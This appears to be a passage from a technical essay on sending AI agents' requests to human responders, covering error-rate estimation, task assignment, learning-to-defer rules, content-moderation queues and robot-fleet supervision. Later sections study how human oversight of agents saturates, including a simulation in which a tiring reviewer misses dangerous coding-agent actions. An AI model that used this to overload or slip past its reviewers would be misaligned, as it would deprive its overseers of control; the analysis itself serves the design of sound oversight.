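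## Learning which responder is good at what

The break-even wait in the security example depended on both responders' error rates. An organization that has just deployed its agents doesn't know these rates, and at first it often can't tell whether a request is about security. It has to learn both things from responders' answers, while agents wait for those answers.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

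We could measure a responder's error rate by comparing their answers with the correct ones, but often nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without knowing them. The paper's example was a set of patient records in which several clinicians classify the same patient and sometimes disagree.

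The method works because accurate people agree with each other more often than careless people do. Suppose responders X, Y and Z independently answer the same few hundred yes-or-no questions. X and Y agree on 77% of them, X and Z on 59%, and Y and Z on 56%. If each person's accuracy is above 50% and is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the only accuracies that fit are 95% for X, 80% for Y and 60% for Z. For example, X and Y agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20), which adds up to 77%.

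The full method also covers questions with more than two possible answers and people who answered different questions. It gives each responder an error matrix, which records how often they give each answer for each true answer. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Estimate each responder's error matrix by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
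2. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to people with fewer errors.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization, or EM. Its answer can differ from the majority's. If X says yes while Y and Z say no, yes is 76% likely given the accuracies above, assuming the two answers are equally common.

Error matrices also show one-sided mistakes, which a single accuracy figure would hide. A cautious responder might refuse 30% of safe deletions and approve only 1% of unsafe ones. This person is 70 times as likely to approve a safe deletion as an unsafe one, but only about three times as likely to refuse an unsafe deletion as a safe one.

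The method assumes that responders make errors independently, which is a serious weakness. If most of a team has read the same outdated policy, they will agree on wrong answers, and the method will rate them highly and mark down the one colleague who read the new policy. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) write in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the results also depend heavily on the starting values.

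Collecting overlapping answers also takes time. If 2% of the requests in the running example went to three people instead of one, the extra answers would keep one responder constantly busy, which would use up all the spare capacity of a pool of 26. Responders could instead collect the overlapping answers in quiet hours by answering old questions.

### How many opinions a question needs

Karger, Oh and Shah wanted to know how many people must answer each question to reach a given accuracy. They studied crowdsourcing, in which many strangers do small online tasks for a few cents each and some of them guess. In their model, every task has a yes-or-no answer and each worker has a fixed probability p of being right. The quality of the crowd is

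q = the average of (2p − 1)²

A crowd that always answers correctly has a q of 1, and one that always guesses has a q of 0.

The scheme assigns each task to ℓ workers and each worker to r tasks, pairing them at random before any work starts. It records each answer A as +1 or −1. An algorithm then repeatedly updates two sets of numbers, called messages:

x(i→j) = the sum of A(i,k) × y(k→i) over the other workers k on task i

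y(j→i) = the sum of A(h,j) × x(h→j) over worker j's other tasks h

The first measures how strongly the workers other than j favor +1 on task i. The second measures how well worker j's answers on other tasks agree with the current estimates for those tasks. Leaving out worker j's own answer to task i keeps it from counting as evidence for itself. Finally, the algorithm adds up the answers to each task, weighted by the workers' y values, and takes the sign of the total.

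This scheme needs a number of answers per task proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε) to bring the error rate down to ε. No scheme can improve on that by more than a constant factor for the worst crowd of a given quality. Majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q², which is about 11 when q is 0.3, compared with about 3.3 for 1/q.

The result describes how the number of answers needed per task grows as worker quality falls, but the proven constants are too loose for planning. Suppose 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, so that q is 0.3. Someone who knew which workers were guessing, but could not choose who did which task, would still need 11 answers per task to get the error below 1%, because with fewer, too many tasks would go only to guessers. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach that error only with about 565 answers per task.

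The algorithm also needs enough answers from each worker. When (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is below 1, it does no better than majority voting. Karger and colleagues tested it on color comparisons with 28 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In theory, it should have started to beat majority voting at about five answers per task, but in the test it did so at around eight.

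Trained staff need fewer people answering each request than anonymous crowds do. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time. But sending every request to three people would triple the offered load from 25 to 75, so it makes sense only for high-stakes requests and for measuring skill.

Karger and colleagues also found that choosing later tasks based on earlier answers helps little in the worst case, because crowd workers come and go and a requester who finds a good one can't count on using them again. But an organization sees the same responders every day, so it can use what it learns about them.

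### Why the best responder should not answer everything

Suppose responder A answers 95% of security questions and 90% of data questions correctly, while responder B gets 60% and 85% right. A is better at both. If one question of each type arrives and each person takes one, giving A the security question yields 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80 correct answers on average. Giving A the data question instead yields 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50.

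Economists call this comparative advantage. A's lead is 35 percentage points on security and only 5 on data, so A's time does more good on security. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when one responder is at least as good as the other at everything, the better one should take the questions where their lead is largest, up to as many as they have time for.

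With 100 questions, half of each type, and time for A to answer 60, the choice matters a good deal:

| Questions that go to A | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 security, 10 data | 90.5 |
| 60 at random | 84.5 |
| 50 data, 10 security | 78.5 |

The cost of a wrong answer can reverse the order. If a wrong data answer costs \$5,000 and a wrong security answer costs \$500, A's higher accuracy saves an average of \$250 per data question and \$175 per security question, so A should take the data questions first.

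For any number of requests and responders, let x(i,j) be 1 if request i goes to responder j and 0 if it doesn't. Let v(i,j) be the value of that match, such as the chance of a right answer multiplied by the stakes, and let H(j) be the number of requests that responder j can take. The assignment problem is to

maximize the sum of v(i,j) × x(i,j) over all i and j

so that, for each request i, the x(i,j) add up to 1

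and, for each responder j, the x(i,j) add up to no more than H(j)

Standard algorithms solve this quickly. The problem gets harder if the limits are in minutes and requests vary in length, because a few long requests may not fit into the time any one responder has left.

Wu and colleagues show that the best long-run rule gives each responder a "shadow price" and sends each request to the responder with the highest value minus shadow price. The shadow price reflects what a little more of that responder's time would add. If A has time for 60 questions, time for one more would go to a data question and raise the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. If A has time for only 40, it would go to a security question and raise that chance by 35 points. A manager can use the shadow price to decide whether to free A from other work.

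### Trying people out

All of this requires estimates of v, and an organization that always asks the person with the best record may never find out that somebody else is better. Testing the others means accepting some wrong answers now. A common compromise is Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each person based on their record and picks the person with the highest draw. Suppose a newcomer has answered seven of ten security questions correctly, and an established colleague is known to be right 85% of the time. With no earlier opinion of the newcomer, Thompson sampling would send them about 7% of the next security questions. If the newcomer's record were 70 out of 100, they would get almost none.

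*Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho and Vaughan, 2012) combines this kind of testing with capacity limits. In its model, workers arrive one at a time, some more than once, and each must get a task immediately. The requester limits how many times each type of task is done. For a set share of arrivals, 10% in most of the paper's tests, the algorithm spreads tasks evenly to learn who can do what. It then solves the assignment problem for that sample, which gives a penalty for each type of task. From then on, each worker gets the task with the highest estimated skill minus penalty.

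A greedy rule, which gives each worker the task they do best, uses up the easy tasks too soon and leaves the hard ones for people who can't do them. Ho and Vaughan tested this with 612 Mechanical Turk workers who sorted pictures of ellipses. Everyone did all eight versions of the task, so the researchers could replay different rules on the same data. When the tasks were a mix of easy, medium and hard, the greedy rules started ahead of Ho and Vaughan's algorithm and then fell behind it. When each task needed a different skill, the greedy rules did almost as well as the algorithm.

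Each responder has a separate accuracy for each type of request, so thirty responders and ten types make 300 accuracies to learn. After 100 graded answers, an estimated accuracy of 90% still has a standard error of three percentage points, and collecting 100 answers for every pair would use every request in the running example for 100 hours. Rough estimates are still useful. In the ellipse test, the algorithm's advantage began to level off after 2,000 to 3,000 arrivals.

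### Fraud analysts with limited time

Computer scientists study a related problem called "learning to defer", in which an automated system learns which cases to hand to a human. Most early methods assumed a single human. Those for several experts usually ignored workload, so if one expert was the most accurate on every case, that person got every case.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds workload limits for each person. Its capacity matrix has a row for each batch of cases, such as a day's work, and a column for each expert. Each entry is the number of cases that expert can take from that batch, so a day off is a zero. The system applies these limits only when it assigns cases, so a roster change requires no retraining.

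The method also needs only one expert's decision per training case, whereas earlier methods generally assumed that every expert had judged every case. Alves and colleagues trained a single model for the whole team, with the expert's identity as one of its inputs, to predict whether that expert would be right. A second model estimated the probability of fraud. A solver then assigned the whole batch of cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions. More serious mistakes were given more weight in training.

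They tested it on a public set of a million artificial bank-account applications, based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the flagged cases. The training data contained about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. The earlier method in the comparison trained a separate model for each analyst and sent each case to the highest-scoring one who still had room. Costs are per 100 flagged cases, and accepting one fraudulent application costs 1:

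| Honest applications flagged | Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Random assignment | Earlier method | Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report that the new method did significantly better than the earlier one in five of the six settings and reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. In the first setting, it did no better than random assignment, and both methods were worse than chance at predicting when an analyst would be right. The earlier method failed to beat random assignment in three settings, so routing by estimated skill can easily be wasted effort when the estimates are poor.

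Alves and colleagues credit the shared model of the team, but their method also assigned each batch as a whole instead of one case at a time, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. The analysts were also simulated, so the results do not show how real people would respond to the new mix of cases.

### Learning on the job

Alves and colleagues learned everyone's skills from old records before assigning anything. Wu and colleagues instead update their estimates after each answer. They give each responder a target share of the work and keep a running tally Q of how far that person is above it:

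new Q = old Q + 1 − share, if the person got the last request

new Q = old Q − share, but never below zero, if somebody else did

The next request goes to the person with the highest estimated accuracy minus η × Q, where Q is the person's tally and η sets how strictly the system enforces the target shares. In most of the paper's tests, η was 0.5. Suppose A's target share is 60%. After A gets one request, A's tally is 0.4, which lowers A's next score by 20 percentage points. B would then get a data question but not a security question. If the first three questions are all about security, however, the third goes to B, who is much worse at them. A smaller η would avoid this but let A exceed the target for longer.

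In tests with image, text and customer data, this approach made fewer errors than random assignment with the same division of work. In one test, two classifiers trained at different hospitals each handled half of a set of medical images. The error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had learned from all the test data and had no workload limits.

A greedy version did about as well as Thompson sampling. Wu and colleagues think this is because the shares guarantee every responder some work, so the system keeps learning about all of them. A busy pool should get some of the same benefit, since B has to take security questions whenever A is occupied.

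Assigning 100 cases at a time gave slightly better matches than assigning them one by one, but very large batches were worse because the system learned too slowly. For agents' requests, the delay while a batch fills would probably outweigh the benefit of better matches, except for questions that aren't urgent.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make the automated classifier itself worse, because the system also has to learn which of them to trust. The paper proposes picking one expert for each training case who is both confident and correct. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses systems in which a few experts are the best choice for most cases, which makes it hard to learn when to use the others. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces how much experts must be consulted during training by choosing which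 of them to ask about each example.

### When the type of request is uncertain

An agent's question about a failed database login might concern security or data. Suppose the two are equally likely, and B tries first but can't answer it. B fails on 40% of security questions and 15% of data questions, so the chance that this one is about security rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. The failed attempt took some time, but it also showed that A should probably take the question next.

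*Adaptive Matching for Expert Systems with Uncertain Task Types* (Shah, Gulikers and colleagues, 2017) builds a queueing model around such updates. In its main example, either of two experts can answer the easy half of the questions, but only the first can answer the hard half. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart until an attempt fails, and each attempt takes a minute on average. If the first expert always succeeds, the pair can handle 1.5 questions a minute, a quarter less than the two a minute they could handle if they knew each question's type on arrival.

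Now suppose the first expert solves a hard question on only half of attempts. The best rule can handle one question a minute, while a greedy rule can handle 0.8. Under the greedy rule, both experts prefer new questions because they are more likely to solve them. The first expert therefore spends time on easy questions that the second could have answered, and the hard ones pile up.

The remedy, a "backpressure" rule, takes account of the queue. For each group of similar questions, an expert computes

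weight = number waiting in the group − chance of failure × number waiting in the group that a failed question would join

and takes a question from the group with the highest weight. Hard questions then get attention once enough of them are waiting.

Shah and colleagues simulated the rule with success rates from Math.StackExchange, a website where volunteers answer mathematics questions. Random matching became unstable at about 2.2 questions per unit of time, greedy matching at 3.82 and backpressure at 4.10. But at moderate loads, greedy matching gave shorter delays than backpressure, because short queues contain little information about where the bottleneck is. An organization could normally match each request to the person most likely to answer it successfully, and switch to backpressure when hard questions start to accumulate.

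### A service that searched for people

Aardvark was a service that sent users' questions to people who were likely to know the answer. Horowitz and Kamvar (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, describe how it ranked them. For a question q from user j, each possible answerer i got the score

score = p(i | j) × the sum of p(i | t) × p(t | q) over all topics t

The first term measured how well the two people suited each other, using signals such as mutual friends and similar levels of politeness. The sum measured how well the answerer's knowledge matched the question's likely topics. Aardvark learned which topics each person knew from what they and their friends told it, their online profiles, and the questions they declined or answered badly. Human judges found that 89% of the topics Aardvark assigned to questions were relevant, and that it found 84% of the relevant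 topics.

Aardvark also protected people's time by favoring those who were online and had not recently received a request. Most users got less than one request a day and could decline it without the asker knowing. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *A Social Search Engine Approacheth and Its Name Is Aardvark* (2010), 87.7% of questions got an answer, nearly 60% of those within ten minutes.

Those figures depended on a large supply of responders. In October 2009, Aardvark had 90,361 users and about 3,167 questions a day, or one question for every 29 users. In the running example, each of the 30 responders gets ten questions an hour. Aardvark could ask several people until one agreed to answer, but a busy pool can't do that often.

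### Missing feedback, changing skills and matters of judgment

Most of these methods assume that the system soon learns whether an answer was right. If a responder refuses to let an agent delete an archive, nobody may ever find out whether deletion would have been safe. Mistaken approvals are easier to notice, so a responder who refuses everything can appear very accurate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers feedback that arrives late and only for the cases the system chose to send to a human.

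Good routing can also distort people's records. If A gets only the hardest questions and answers 80% correctly, while B gets easy ones and answers 90% correctly, ranking them by accuracy puts B first even if A is more skilled. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone randomly chosen cases. If 3% of the requests in the running example went to random responders, each person would need about eight 40-hour weeks to answer 100 of them. A hundred answers per person are enough to compare people's overall accuracy, but not their skill at each of ten types of request.

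Skills can change before such a record is complete. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for experts whose accuracy drifts, for example through fatigue, and who are available only at certain times. Its method gets feedback only about the expert who answered. Giving recent answers more weight helps a system notice changes but leaves it with less evidence. A responder who gets one question of each type an hour needs 100 hours to build up 100 answers of one type. If somebody checks only a tenth of the answers, getting 100 checked ones takes about six months of full-time work. After a major software update, a short test using old questions with known answers would probably reveal more than waiting for the averages to change.

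Many requests have no right answer to learn from. When Claude Code asks a user to choose between approaches, for example, two competent engineers may prefer different ones, and the Dawid-Skene method would treat the less popular preference as an error. For these questions, the system should find out who has the authority to decide and will be affected by the result. A useful measure of routing is how often that person reverses a decision someone else made for them.

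## Deciding whether a case should join the human queue

The agent, or the software around it, first has to decide whether to ask for help. The usual rule is a fixed confidence threshold. For example, if the AI's estimated chance of being right is below 90%, the case goes to a responder; otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

A fixed threshold does not account for the delay that each case causes for the others. By the Erlang C formula, one additional request in the pool of 26 responders adds about 127 minutes to the total waiting time across all requests, although its own wait averages only four minutes. In the pool of 30, it adds less than four minutes to the total.

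Suppose a wrong answer costs \$100, a responder's five minutes cost \$5, and each minute of waiting costs 25 cents. The full cost of asking is then about \$6 with 30 responders and \$37 with 26. If responders are always right, asking is worthwhile when the AI's chance of being right is below 94% with 30 responders, but only when it is below 63% with 26. The threshold could therefore change this much when four responders go to lunch.

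### The cost of one more case

Those figures are long-run averages, but the delay at any given moment depends on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best rule for a system in which a language model answers each question and experts, who are assumed to be always right, can review the answer. At most one new question arrives in each round.

Let h be the chance that the model's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer, R the cost of a review and b the number of cases already in the queue. Let F(b) be the expected cost of everything that happens later if the queue holds b cases. Deferring the question costs R now and F(b + 1) later. Accepting the model's answer costs (1 − h) × L on average now and F(b) later. Deferring is therefore cheaper if

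(1 − h) × L > R + F(b + 1) − F(b)

The left side is the expected cost of the model's error, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the future congestion that one more case adds. To find F, the system starts from the last round, where the future is simple to calculate, and works backward.

The last round is also a simple example because no new questions will follow, so the only added congestion is the new case's own wait. In the paper's tests, with costs scaled so that a wrong answer costs \$100, a review costs \$25 and each case in the queue costs \$3 a round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing one case in each round. With b cases ahead of it, the new case takes (b + 1)/0.35 rounds on average to finish, and each round after the first costs \$3.

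| Cases already in the queue | Added cost of waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$5.57 | 69% |
| 2 | \$22.71 | 52% |
| 4 | \$39.86 | 35% |
| 7 | \$65.57 | 9% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to an expert when the queue is empty, but not when two cases are waiting. In earlier rounds, the chance of being right must be even lower for a case to go to an expert, because each new case also delays later ones.

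Higher stakes largely cancel the effect of the backlog. If a wrong answer to this one question cost \$1,000, the threshold with four cases waiting would be 94% instead of 35%. The question about deleting the customer archive would therefore go to a person no matter how long the queue was. The model leaves out safe defaults, such as keeping the archive for now. When a safe default exists, the rule should compare asking a person with both the default and the agent's best guess.

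### Learning only from the cases people review

Applying the rule requires estimating h, and a model's confidence can be a poor guide to it. In the tests in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and a smaller one was right 68% of the time. When fewer than 20 agreed, accuracy barely varied with the score.

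The system therefore has to learn from expert reviews how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. But an expert reviews an answer only if the system defers the question, and only after working through the queue ahead of it. Each review also takes up some of the experts' time.

Using the average of the labels so far can fail badly. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, the estimate is too high and the system stops deferring questions at that level, so it gets no more labels to correct the estimate. In 100 runs on the same set of competition mathematics problems, this greedy method's extra loss ranged from the equivalent of 11 wrong answers to more than 10,000, depending on early luck.

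For each confidence level, the paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, deliberately applies the deferral rule to the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, a level with 8 right answers out of 10 counts as about 10% accurate, one with 80 out of 100 as 55%, and one with 800 out of 1,000 as 73%. Questions at levels with few reviews therefore keep going to the experts when the queue has room. This caution requires many reviews. At a threshold of 69%, the system would need about 450 before it stopped deferring questions at a level that is right 80% of the time.

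The paper measures performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best rule that could be chosen if every level's accuracy were known from the start. With K confidence levels and T questions, KL-PBD's regret grows no faster than K × log(T)/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any level's accuracy and a threshold it has to meet. If some accuracies lie very close to a threshold, the regret can grow roughly as √(K × T). Quadrupling the number of questions then about doubles the regret, so the regret per question still shrinks. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

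The tests used three Qwen models and three sets of questions: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and MedMCQA. This table shows the larger model's results on MedMCQA after 100,000 questions, with the cost of one wrong answer as the unit:

| Rule | Considers the queue | Learns accuracy from reviews | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| KL-PBD | Yes | Yes | 100 |
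| Greedy average | Yes | Yes | 2,200 |
| Score taken as the accuracy | Yes | No | 2,600 |
| Fixed confidence threshold | No | No | 5,300 |
| Learning that ignores the queue | No | Yes | 7,600 |

The fixed threshold had about twice the regret of the queue-aware rule, although both trusted the score. Part of that gap may come from the threshold's setup, which assumed all scores were equally common. But the two rules did equally well in a separate test where experts finished each case before the next arrived, so most of the extra regret seems to come from congestion.

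KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, the model's confidence score was already close to its true accuracy, and trusting that score did slightly better. An organization whose AI has well-calibrated confidence scores therefore has less to gain from this learning.

These tests used the data sets' answer keys in place of human experts and gave every review the same average length. Questions that are hard for the model may well take people longer too, in which case deferring them would take more human time than the rule assumes.

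### Posts that do harm while they wait

Social networks face the same decision on a large scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

In their model, the AI keeps or removes each post as soon as it arrives, and can also send it to a reviewer, who reverses the decision if it was wrong. Until the reviewer reverses it, a wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's lifetime, either by leaving a harmful post up or by keeping a harmless one down. An agent whose action is easy to undo can likewise act first and have somebody check later.

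Their algorithm, BACID, sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period if the AI decides alone, ℓ is the post's lifetime and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), for K types of post and a longest lifetime of ℓ_max. With two types that both last 200 periods, β is 1/20. If leaving the first type to the AI costs 0.5 per period on average, the system sends one to review whenever five or fewer of that type are waiting. If the second type costs only 0.1 per period, it goes to review only when at most one is waiting.

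When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the post type with the largest μ × Q, where μ is how fast reviewers handle that type and Q is the number of posts of that type waiting. It then assigns the reviewer the oldest of those posts. This prioritizes long queues, especially those whose posts are quick to review.

Sending some posts to human review can prevent more harm than sending all or none. Suppose one post arrives in every period, and the reviewers finish a review in half of the periods. Ideally, half of the posts would get a prompt review, which would halve the harm compared with leaving everything to the AI. If every post goes to review, the queue grows until most posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone sees them. At least two-thirds of the harm then remains, even though the reviewers are always working.

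Lykouris and Weng prove that the average regret of these two policies can grow in proportion to the lifetime of the posts. A fixed threshold can do as badly as leaving everything to the AI, since all the arriving posts may fall on the wrong side of it. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime. If posts last 100 times as long, its bound rises tenfold, while the regret of the simple policies can rise a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which the regret of every fixed deterministic policy grows at least as fast as the square root of the lifetime.

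In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with a policy that adjusted to current arrival rates and staffing but not to the queue. BACID's regret stayed close to zero and the other policy's was much higher, so a policy that accounts for staffing still needs to account for the queue.

Platforms often send reviewers the borderline posts, those whose expected harm is close to zero. That works if all types of post are equally unpredictable, but otherwise it can waste reviewers' time. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good. The AI has no reason to prefer keeping or removing them, but its mistakes lose only 0.05 units per post on average. Now suppose 70% of posts of another type do 10 units of good and 30% do 10 units of harm. The AI should clearly keep these posts, but doing so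 causes an average of 3 units of avoidable harm per post, so a review is worth 60 times as much.

The system also has to learn how harmful each type of content is, and again it learns only from reviews. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where long-lived text posts fill the queue and short-lived videos arrive later. Even with optimistic estimates of what a review would achieve, texts always take priority. With high probability, nobody ever reviews a video, and the AI leaves up all the videos, 95% of which are harmful.

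The remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post at a time and is reviewed first. It takes posts from types that the system can't yet classify with confidence. Reviewing one video may prevent little harm by itself, but the label improves decisions on every later video. The loss due to learning then shrinks over time.

With thousands of types, counting only posts of the same type would badly understate the queue. A third version of the algorithm therefore groups types that take about equally long to review and counts all the posts in the group. For agents' requests, this would mean grouping the backlog by handling time instead of by subject.

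### When the AI becomes less reliable

An AI system can get worse when the cases it receives change, even if its software stays the same. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system that switches at random between a normal state and states in which the same confidence score means more errors. They prove that in any given state, the system should escalate fewer cases as the backlog grows.

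When reliability drops, errors become more likely, which is a reason to escalate more cases. But if the drop is likely to last, the queue will also be longer in the future, so the time each review takes now is more valuable, which is a reason to escalate fewer. Wang and Rachev show that the system should escalate more if the immediate rise in harm from errors is at least as large as the rise in harm from congestion. That condition is hard to check in practice because the harm from congestion depends on the escalation rule.

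Their other main result is a limit on what any threshold can achieve. Suppose safety requires people to review 250 cases an hour in normal times and 600 when the AI is unreliable, and the pool of 26 can handle 312. If the AI is unreliable 10% of the time, the average is 285 and the pool can keep up in the long run. If it is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 320, so either the queue grows without limit or the AI has to decide cases the organization considers too risky. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention this kind of saturated oversight among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

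An organization that passes the long-run test still needs extra responders it can call in, or a way to pause the agents. In the 10% case, the backlog grows by 288 cases during every hour that the AI is unreliable, and 26 people have little spare time to clear it.

Wang and Rachev also report a simulation in which their rule cut costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold. The figure is unreliable because they put the combined capacity of five reviewers, who each finish 1.2 tasks a minute, at 7.5 tasks a minute instead of 6.

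Another way to shorten the queue is to give the AI more resources for its own attempt. In *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026), a chatbot tries every task first, and its chance of success rises in proportion to the resources it gets. Failed tasks join a separate queue for each type, and the system also chooses which queue the human serves. It must learn how well the chatbot and the human do on each type. The proposed policy's regret grows roughly as K × √T for K types and T tasks, and no queue grows in proportion to time.

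For an agent, the extra resources might be a longer search of the company's files before it asks for help. This would make most sense when responders are busy, and for the kinds of question that a search often answers. But the model of Montanari and colleagues assumes that the system always detects when the chatbot has failed. An agent that searched longer and became confident in a wrong answer would not ask for help, so the queue would shorten just as much as if the agent had solved the problem.

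### Reviewers who make mistakes

All four of these models assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers are wrong with probability e, a review prevents less harm, and the rule becomes

(1 − h − e) × L > R + F(b + 1) − F(b)

A 10% error rate lowers the thresholds in the last-round example by ten percentage points, from 69% to 59% when the queue is empty and from 35% to 25% when four cases are waiting.

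Reviewers' mistakes also distort the system's estimate of the model's accuracy. Suppose a model and a reviewer each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree on only 82% of the questions. A system that treats the reviewer's answers as the truth would therefore estimate the model's accuracy at 82% and send more of its answers to the reviewer.

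Reviewers may make more mistakes as they get through more cases. If so, an extra case delays the other reviews and makes them slightly less accurate. Suppose somebody reviews 100 cases in a shift, and one more raises their error rate by 0.1 percentage points. The other 100 cases would then contain 0.1 more errors on average. If each wrong answer costs \$100, that adds \$10 to the right side of the rule, along with the cost of congestion.

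*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while checking actions proposed by coding agents. The test set had 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. A program scored each action's risk and escalated those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

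| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the safest choice was to escalate between 64% and 72% of the actions, and escalating all of them let more danger through. Turan assumed a steep fatigue curve rather than fitting one to measurements of real people. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews is at their worst after 65, and from then on misses four in five dangerous actions. The simulation shows that more oversight can make a system less safe, but 64% and 72% are not suitable targets.

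The measured evidence on workload is indirect. The Shanghai supermarket study timed cashiers but did not count their mistakes. The nurses' triage levels were influenced by crowding, which shows that pressure can change people's judgment but not how quickly accuracy falls as reviews accumulate. Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions and proposed a study to measure one.

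An organization can work out how much reviewer fatigue would matter before measuring it. Suppose agents propose 100 actions in a shift, and a program sorts them into 60 riskier ones, 12 of which are dangerous, and 40 that look safe, one of which is dangerous. A reviewer who checks only the 60 catches 90% of the dangerous actions among them. On average, 2.2 dangerous actions get through, because the reviewer misses 1.2 and nobody checks the one in the other group. If the reviewer checks all 100, fewer get through only if the catch rate stays above 83%, so a drop of seven percentage points from fatigue would cancel the benefit of the 40 extra reviews.

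The organization could find out whether the rate drops that much by planting cases with known answers among the real ones on both light and heavy days. Reliably telling 90% from 83% takes about 370 planted cases for each kind of day, or about 62 hours of reviewing in total at five minutes a case. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted cases, and each person should work on both kinds of day, because otherwise a difference between people could look like fatigue.

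## Coordinating the questions of many agents that share one human

The rules for joining the queue compare one new case with the number of cases ahead of it. They don't account for the fact that another agent may be about to find its own answer, which would free the person sooner. When one person looks after a handful of agents, a program can evaluate all the agents' situations together. Roboticists worked on a similar problem before coding agents became common.

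### Sharing a few people among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides a few supervisors among many robots that all run the same control software. A priority function gives each robot a score at every time step. A supervisor who becomes free goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping, and stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. The software also learns from what the supervisors do, which can prevent later requests.

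Their best priority function puts stuck robots first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots likely to get stuck. At the start, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because demonstrations improve the software more than resetting robots that will soon fail again. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 simulated supervisors, the fleet completed up to 8.8 times as many tasks per unit of human time as with the other methods.

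With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a robot may be unsure only because people choose at random between equally good moves, in which case it doesn't need help. The same is true of a coding agent that is unsure which of two good designs to use. The model also assumes that supervisors can switch between robots instantly and always know what is going on, which is far from true of people returning to an agent's work.

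*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that can get stuck at any step of their work. Planning for the whole fleet at once soon becomes impractical, since ten robots with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. The paper instead treats the problem as a restless bandit, in which only a few options can get attention at a time while the others keep changing.

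The usual shortcut for such problems is the Whittle index. If each minute of help had a price, a robot's index would be the price at which helping it is as good as leaving it alone. The operator helps the robot with the highest index. Suppose robots A and B are stuck, which costs \$1 a minute each, and help frees either of them in two minutes on average. Without help, A would take ten minutes to get free and B would take four. Two minutes of help therefore save \$8 for A and \$2 for B, so their indices are \$4 and \$1 a minute, and the operator helps A first.

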